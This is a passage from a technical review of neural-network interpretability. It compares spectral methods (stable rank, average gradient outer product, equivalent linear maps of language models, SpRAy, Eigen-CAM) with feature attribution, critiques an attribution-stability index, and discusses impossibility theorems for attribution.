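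Both directions occur in practice, at least for the spectra of weights. In *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs*, Sanyal, Torr and Dokania (2019) trained two versions of a 110-layer image classifier with the same product bound on the Lipschitz constant. Cutting the stable rank of the layers to 30% of its original value made the network much less sensitive to noise, measured as the change in the output divided by the size of the output. For a single matrix, this relative sensitivity is at least the stable rank, according to *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018).

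*MSign* (Ren, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite problem in language models. In a 5-million-parameter model, the stable rank of the weights dropped sharply around step 20,000, just before the gradients exploded. If the sum of squared weights stays roughly constant, a lower stable rank means a larger spectral norm. The top singular directions of neighbouring layers also became more aligned, so the large norms multiplied instead of partly cancelling. Setting the nonzero singular values equal about every 100 steps prevented the failures in models of up to 3 billion parameters. A penalty on spectral entropy, which Katende recommends for stability, would push these weights in the wrong direction unless it also limited the top singular value.

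### The attribution condition number

For explanations, Katende defines an attribution condition number, the largest singular value of the input Jacobian divided by the median. Katende argues that a high value means unstable attributions and that higher entropy lowers it. Together, these claims conflict with the advice to penalise entropy.

The claimed link with entropy also fails. Singular values of 3, 1 and 1 have an entropy of 0.95 and a condition number of 3. Singular values of 3, 1.9 and 0.1 have the same sum and a lower entropy, 0.75, but a better condition number, 1.58. The two measures can disagree because entropy depends on every singular value, but this condition number uses only the largest and the median.

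The condition number describes the Jacobian at one input, not how the Jacobian changes between inputs. A linear network with singular values of 1,000, 1 and 1 has an attribution condition number of 1,000, even though its gradients are the same at every input.

### What the experiments measured

Katende first compared entropy with attribution instability, measured as the average change in the gradient under small perturbations. On MNIST and CIFAR, the correlations across individual images were weak, and on MNIST they varied between random seeds. Katende interprets this to mean that spectral quantities constrain the range of instability but do not rank individual inputs. However, one would also expect weak correlations if the Jacobian's spectrum had little to do with attribution instability.

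A second experiment compared models trained with and without spectral regularisation. The attribution distance is a "Fréchet-like" distance between the distributions of attributions under perturbation.

| Dataset | Regularised | Spectral entropy | Attribution condition number | Attribution distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 3.101 | 1.183 | 220.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 3.102 | 1.124 | 51.2 |
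| CIFAR-100 | No | 3.900 | 1.270 | 47.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 3.901 | 1.260 | 14.1 |

The distance fell by 77% and 70%, while entropy hardly changed. Katende attributes the improvement to the suppression of extreme singular directions. But the condition number, which such suppression should reduce, fell by only 5% and 1%.

Smaller gradients could explain the whole pattern. Dividing every gradient by the same number leaves entropy and the condition number unchanged. If the attribution distance is in squared units, as the standard Fréchet distance is, gradients 2.1 times smaller on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 times smaller on CIFAR-100 would produce the reported falls in distance without making the relative scores any steadier. Reporting the average gradient length, or normalising the attributions before measuring the distance, would show whether this is the explanation.

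The paper also reports an entropy of 3.10, but the input Jacobian of a ten-class network has at most ten nonzero singular values, so its entropy cannot exceed $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats. Either the paper measures entropy in bits, for which the maximum is 3.32, or the value is for another matrix.

The paper gives no formula for the regulariser and reports no accuracies, architectures or error bars. Its CIFAR results do not include the index. Without accuracies, we can't tell whether the regularised models simply learned less. No independent test of the index seems to have appeared since Katende posted the paper on 1 February 2026.

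### Better evidence for regularisation

Other experiments have distinguished smaller gradients from steadier ones. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) divides the spectral norm of the input Hessian by the length of the gradient. Multiplying this normalised curvature by the length of a small perturbation gives an approximate upper bound on the relative change in the gradient.

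They reduced it by limiting the spectral norms of the layers and replacing ReLU with a version of softplus. The network learns the sharpness $\beta$ of this softplus, and the loss includes a penalty on $\beta$. The table gives results on CIFAR-100 for gradients of the loss.

| Training | Average gradient length | Normalised curvature | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% |
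| Low-curvature design | 22.0 | 70 | 77.3% |
| Penalty on gradient length | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% |
| Both | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% |

The low-curvature design cut the normalised curvature to about a quarter without shrinking the gradients. A quantity based on the size of the Jacobian would not reflect this improvement. When the design was combined with a gradient penalty, relative changes in the gradient under random noise were about ten times smaller than in the standard network. The penalty alone made gradients 2.2 times smaller with almost no loss of accuracy, so a reduction large enough to explain Katende's results would not be unusual.

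Penalising the gradient lowered the normalised curvature too, which suggests that Jacobian regularisation can make attributions steadier. For attributions based on log-probabilities there is a good reason. Within one linear region of a ReLU network, the input Hessian of a negative log-probability is

$$J^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\right)J,$$

where $p$ holds the class probabilities and $J$ is the Jacobian of the scores before the softmax. Its spectral norm is at most $\frac12\|J\|_2^2$, so a smaller Jacobian limits the curvature between the jumps at region boundaries. The argument doesn't apply to gradients of the raw class scores, which change only at the jumps.

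*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) measures how much a deliberate attack changes attributions. It scales every attribution to length one so that smaller gradients cannot produce a better score. The score runs from 0 for no change to about 2 for a reversed attribution. These are the results for ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ten classes of photographs.

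| Training | Attribution sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.61 | 77% |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.11 | 84% |
| Large learning rate | 0.10 | 83% |
| Adversarial training | 0.21 | 78% |
| Softplus substituted after training | 0.00 | 10% |

These results are much better evidence than Katende's that regularising the Jacobian makes attributions more stable. The penalty, which follows *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019), reduced the typical rotation of the attribution from about 36 degrees to 6, but training took about four times as long. The most stable network, in the last row, was no more accurate than chance, so any stability score has to be reported with accuracy.

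A large learning rate did as well as the penalty without extra computation. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that training near the edge of stability limits sharpness, which in turn limits the curvature with respect to the input. A unified index would need this kind of link between training and explanations, but their proof assumes that training is close to convergence. It also assumes that a ratio comparing the size of the activations with the weights and input gradients does not fall as the learning rate rises. They checked the ratio on a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits.

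A network with steadier outputs can have less stable explanations by some measures. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that adversarial training made saliency maps more stable under input noise but worsened their relative output stability, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the output. On CIFAR-10, this score rose from 2.33 to 2.55 (lower is better), and accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.5%. Part of the increase in the score may come from the measure itself, because steadier outputs make the denominator smaller.

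The benefit of large learning rates also depends on the attribution method. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that it often did not extend to attributions based on attention weights. Larger learning rates increase the spectral norm of the QK matrix, which lets attention concentrate on fewer tokens and lets an attacker shift it further. When they replaced softmax attention with a version whose weights need not sum to one, large learning rates could make these attributions more robust, although the effect depended strongly on the nonlinear function.

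## Spectral analysis and feature attribution compared

Averaged attribution scores can miss a combination of inputs that the spectrum of a matrix reveals. Take two functions of independent standard normal inputs:

$$f = (x_1+x_2)^2, \qquad g = \sqrt{2}\,(x_1^2+x_2^2).$$

For both functions, the mean squared derivative with respect to each input is 8, so averaged gradient scores cannot tell them apart. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) also records how the derivatives vary together. It is the average of $\nabla f(x)\,\nabla f(x)^\top$ over the data, which here gives

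$$G_f = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 8\\ 8 & 8\end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_g = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0\\ 0 & 8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 16 and 0 for $f$, with the top eigenvector along $(1,1)$, and 8 and 8 for $g$. The matrix shows that $f$ depends only on the sum of its inputs, whereas averaging each score separately loses this information. Comparing the gradients at many inputs could also reveal it, because the two derivatives of $f$ are always equal.

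| | Feature attribution | Spectral analysis |
|---|---|---|
| What it takes in | The network, one input and often a baseline | A matrix. Weights need no data, but Jacobians, kernels and activations do |
| What it returns | A score for each input feature, for one output | Eigenvalues or singular values, with directions that still need names |
| Whom it can inform | A person affected by a decision, or someone checking it | A developer or researcher studying training or the whole network |
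| Cost | One backward pass for a gradient, often thousands of evaluations for Shapley values | One SVD per weight matrix, reusable for every input. A Hessian costs far more |
| How to notice a wrong answer | Change the feature and see whether the output responds as the score implies | Change the activations along the direction, and compare with random directions or an untrained network |

A bank can tell a loan applicant that a low income counted against the application, then check this by rerunning the model with a higher income. The applicant can't understand a singular vector of a hidden layer until someone names it, and the name can be wrong even if the vector is exact. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the word lists used to interpret the early feed-forward layers gave almost no information about those layers' effects.

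### The average gradient outer product and learned weights

The AGOP combines the two approaches, since it consists of gradient attributions and its eigenvectors are the directions to which the output is most sensitive on average. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that training builds this matrix into the weights. For each layer of a trained fully connected network, they claim that

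$$W^\top W \propto \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^\top,$$

where $h_i$ is the layer's input for example $i$ and the gradient is with respect to $h_i$. The eigenvectors of $W^\top W$ are the layer's input singular vectors. If the claim holds, a layer's largest singular values therefore mark the directions that most affect the output, which would justify reading a layer through its top input directions.

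Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this by training networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks. After they subtracted the initial weights, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. For the first layers of networks trained on photographs of faces, the correlation was at least 0.97. They proved the claim only for restricted cases, such as training on a single example from zero initial weights.

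The recursive feature machine is a learning method built on the AGOP. It fits a kernel predictor, uses the predictor's AGOP to stretch the inputs along the important directions, and fits again. Its average accuracy on the tabular tasks was 85.4%, compared with 83.8% for the same type of kernel without the AGOP step and 79.4% for neural networks. The AGOP evidently finds useful directions in data, but this result does not establish that neural networks find them the same way.

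In a network that detected lipstick with 90.8% accuracy, the diagonal of the average gradient outer product (AGOP) highlighted the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test photograph with one person's lips lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points, whereas replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2. The diagonal is the mean squared gradient for each pixel, so averaged feature attribution would have revealed the same shortcut without eigenvectors.

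### Where the link to the weights fails

The relationship depends on depth, even in networks without nonlinearities. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that with $L$ layers and very small training steps,

$$W_1^\top W_1 = G^{1/L},$$

where $G$ is the AGOP with respect to the input. They assume that neighbouring layers start balanced, meaning that $W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1} = W_l W_l^\top$. For two layers this gives

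$$G = W_1^\top W_2^\top W_2 W_1 = W_1^\top W_1 W_1^\top W_1 = (W_1^\top W_1)^2,$$

and each further layer raises the power by one. In a five-layer network, AGOP eigenvalues of 32 and 1 correspond to eigenvalues of only 2 and 1 for the weights. If the layers do not start balanced, weight decay gradually balances them.

With nonlinearities, there may be no suitable power at all. Tansley and colleagues' example is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, with inputs spread evenly over the four quadrants. A network with two neurons and no biases must devote one neuron to each input, so with equal scaling $W^\top W$ is the identity. But the AGOP is

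$$G = \frac14\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0.75 and 0.25, and no positive power of it is proportional to the identity.

The same example shows that the high Pearson correlations supporting the claim are poor evidence that two matrices have similar spectra. Pearson correlation subtracts each matrix's mean entry before comparing the matrices. Here it equals exactly 1, because each matrix has one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else. With 100 inputs and 100 neurons it is still 1, although the largest eigenvalue of $G$ is 101 times each of the others and the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ are all equal. Cosine similarity, which does not subtract the means, falls to 0.20.

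Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, constructed a more extreme failure. A two-layer network had to learn $0.02\,x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, but all but about one in 100,000 inputs were $(1,1,0,0)$. At that input the gradient is $(0.02, 0.02, 0, 0)$, so the AGOP is concentrated on $x_1$ and $x_2$. The weights, however, must mainly represent the much larger term $x_3x_4$, and their cosine similarity with the AGOP was below 0.07. The AGOP can thus miss a computation that matters only on rare inputs, which may be the one an investigator is looking for.

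They propose replacing the AGOP with a condition that holds exactly when training with weight decay of strength $\lambda$ has converged:

$$W^\top W = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^n (\nabla_h \ell_i)\,h_i^\top,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. To derive it, set the gradient of the total loss with respect to $W$ to zero and multiply by $W^\top$. In the rare-input experiment, the two sides had a cosine similarity of 0.994. But on ordinary images their correlation stayed low for most of training, so the condition describes finished networks better than it explains how they learn. For one family of kernels, Boix-Adsera and colleagues also found that it has nearly the same form as the AGOP, which helps explain why the AGOP usually works.

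The AGOP also inherits a weakness of gradients. Tansley and colleagues consider the function

$$x_2 + \frac1n\cos(n^2x_1).$$

At $n=10$, the function never differs from $x_2$ by more than 0.1, but its mean squared derivative is 50 with respect to $x_1$ and 1 with respect to $x_2$. The top eigenvector points along $x_1$, which has almost no influence on the output.

The method has spread despite these counterexamples. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) lists monitoring and steering AI models among its applications. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) takes concept directions from the AGOP's eigenvectors, which can capture a concept that needs several directions. These applications do not require the AGOP to match the network's weights, so the counterexamples do not directly undermine them.

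### A language model as a linear map

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, by James Golden, builds its linear map of a language model by freezing everything that makes the model nonlinear: the attention weights, the scale factors in normalisation, and the gates that multiply activations in the feed-forward layers. With these fixed at their values for a particular text, the final vector is

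$$y = \sum_i J_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $J_i$ is a matrix. The method needs gated activations and linear layers without bias terms. It covers models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, among others, and reproduces their output with a relative error below $10^{-13}$.

The map also provides feature attributions. Multiplying $J_ix_i$ by a word's row of the unembedding matrix gives the contribution of token $i$ to that word's logit, and these contributions sum exactly to the logit. The SVD of $J_i$ separates the token's contribution into directions.

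For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B's most likely next word was "most". The leading output directions decoded to possible next words, including "most" and "first". The input directions decoded to words from the text, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to some with no clear connection to it. A few directions dominated. Over 100 short phrases, the average stable rank of the first token's matrix was 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. At a stable rank of 1.01, the second singular value is at most a tenth of the first.

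These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because many linear maps reproduce the same output. One of them is

$$J_i = \frac{y\,x_i^\top}{\sum_j\|x_j\|^2}.$$

A rank-one map can have the token's own embedding as its input direction and an output direction that decodes to the predicted word, whatever happens inside the model. Golden's maps contain more than this. In Qwen 3 14B, singular vectors with smaller singular values decoded to related words such as "highway" and "coast", although the lists became intelligible only in the later layers. Comparing the maps with those of a randomly initialised model would help show how much of this structure comes from training.

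The frozen map also differs from the true derivative, so it may not predict what happens when the input changes. For example, the Swish function multiplies $x$ by a gate, $1/(1+e^{-x})$. Freezing the gate at $x=-2$ gives a coefficient of 0.12 and the correct output of −0.24. That coefficient is positive, but the true slope is −0.09, so increasing $x$ lowers the output. Golden notes that the map can be extremely different a short distance from the original embeddings.

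In a pilot test of steering, Golden computed the map for "The Golden Gate" at a middle layer and mixed its output into the activations for another text. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge". The paper gives one such example for each of three models, too few to show how reliably the method works.

Computing the full matrices for eight tokens took about 10 seconds for Llama 3.2 3B on a 24-gigabyte GPU. For Qwen 3 14B in double precision, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* reports 20 seconds on a 40-gigabyte GPU. That memory figure looks too low, because the weights alone would occupy about 112 gigabytes. The Lanczos algorithm allows longer texts because it computes only the leading singular vectors. It can compute 16 per token for up to 100 tokens in Gemma 3 4B, or one per token for just over 400 tokens on an 80-gigabyte GPU.

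### Eigenvectors of attribution maps

Spectral methods can also organise attributions. Inspecting thousands of heatmaps by hand is slow, so Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). The title refers to a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues. SpRAy looks for similar shortcuts in a classifier:

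1. Compute an attribution map for every image in a class, using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).
2. Shrink the maps and build a graph that connects similar ones.
3. Use the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the graph to divide the maps into clusters.
4. Inspect the clusters to find out what strategy each one represents.

In its simplest form, the third step uses the graph Laplacian $D-A$, where $A$ holds the similarities between maps and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of its row sums. Suppose two pairs of maps have a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.05 between maps from different pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.2, 2.1 and 2.1. The two small values before the gap indicate two clusters, and the eigenvector for 0.2, $(1,1,-1,-1)$, shows which maps belong together.

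Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an older type of image classifier and found four strategies for recognising horses. One focused on the horse and rider, another on hurdles and similar surroundings, and the other two on a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. To confirm that the classifier was using the tag, they pasted it onto a picture of a car, and the prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

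Clusters of LRP maps need to be confirmed as classifier strategies because the maps can be almost the same for every class. The clusters might reflect what the images contain rather than what the classifier uses to decide.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy to larger datasets and uses the gap between eigenvalues to rank classes for inspection. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies SpRAy to brain scans. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used SpRAy to label which training images contained a misleading cue. It performed poorly when the cues were complex or when very few images lacked the usual cue. The second case is a serious limitation because those few images are the ones that reveal whether a classifier depends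 on the cue. The most consistently effective correction method in their study did not need such labels.

Eigen-CAM, which Mohammed Bany Muhammad and Mohammed Yeasin introduced in 2020, uses the SVD to make the heatmap itself. It arranges the last convolutional layer's activations in a matrix $A$, with a row for each image position and a column for each channel. The heatmap is $Av_1$, where $v_1$ is the top input singular vector. The method needs no gradients and only one forward pass, but it also ignores the class score. Take three positions, with one channel that responds to a cat and one that responds to a dog:

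$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0\\ 0 & 3\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1\\ 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Av_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 5\\ 0\\ 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Eigen-CAM can show what dominates a layer's activations, but it cannot explain why the network preferred one class to another. If its map highlights a cat in an image, it highlights the cat even when the question is why the network also predicted "dog".

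### Tests on the same task

Direct comparisons are rare. In the closest one, Lapuschkin and colleagues first inspected a neural network's heatmaps by hand for all 20 classes and noticed nothing wrong with its aeroplane predictions. Using SpRAy, they then found that one of the network's strategies relied on the padding added to make images square, which for aeroplanes was usually plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. Manual inspection and SpRAy both used LRP maps, so this supports adding a spectral step to attribution rather than replacing it. It is also a single case, with no measure of how thorough the manual inspection was.

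Muhammad and Yeasin reported that Eigen-CAM located objects better than gradient-based heatmaps did. A map scores well on that test if it covers the object, whether or not the network relied on the object, so the test does not establish which method explains predictions better.

No published study seems to compare the spectra of weights, Hessians or activations with feature attribution on the same interpretability task, so claims that either approach gives better explanations have little direct support. One could test such claims by planting known shortcuts in the training data, giving some investigators attribution maps and others singular vectors, and counting how many shortcuts each group finds in the same amount of time.

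### Impossibility results for attribution

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the most common form of Shapley attribution, have both properties.

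Suppose a user wants to know from the scores whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output. Let $p$ be the probability of recognising a rising model and $q$ the probability of recognising a falling one, each in the worst case. For a sufficiently flexible class of models, the theorem states that

$$p \le 1-q,$$

which is no better than guessing. A model with one feature shows why. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness requires the score to be $f(1)-f(0)$. The function $f(x)=x$ gets a score of 1. So does a function that rises from 0 to 1.5 at $x=0.5$ and then falls to 1 at $x=1$, although raising the input slightly has the opposite effect.

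A worst-case theorem may not describe ordinary networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, no method clearly beat guessing.

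The alternative they suggest is to change the feature and run the model again. If the output changes at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, their formula gives the probability of detecting a change larger than $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$ after $n$ random trials:

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five trials are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of trials needed rises exponentially when features may act together, and ten features require roughly 20,000.

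Spectral methods fall outside the theorem because their results do not have to add up to the output, but a similar limit applies to them. The functions $f$ and $-f$ have the same AGOP, and their Jacobians have the same singular values. Any test that uses only these quantities must give the same answer for both functions, so again $p\le 1-q$. Keeping the singular vectors with their signs avoids this problem, since the full SVD of $J(x)$ contains everything in the Jacobian. The SVD then works exactly as well for this question as the gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues proved reliable for small enough changes.

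The contributions in Golden's frozen map add up to the output, but the Swish example shows that the map can give the wrong direction for a change. The weights alone cannot determine that direction either, because the slopes in the Jacobian depend on the input.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated, no ranking can at once reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. The core proof assumes only that retraining can produce models that rank two features in opposite orders. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that changed in this way. Averaging the scores of at least 25 models reduced reversals to below 1%, but equally useful features then tied.

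The AGOP does not escape this. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, one training run may produce $f=x_1$ and another $f=x_2$. Their predictions are identical, but their top eigenvectors, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, are at right angles. One possible remedy is to multiply each gradient by the covariance matrix of the inputs before forming the AGOP. With inputs of variance 1, this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1\\ 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0\\ 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1\\ 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

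The direction is now stable and identifies the two inputs as a pair, but it no longer shows which of them a particular network uses.
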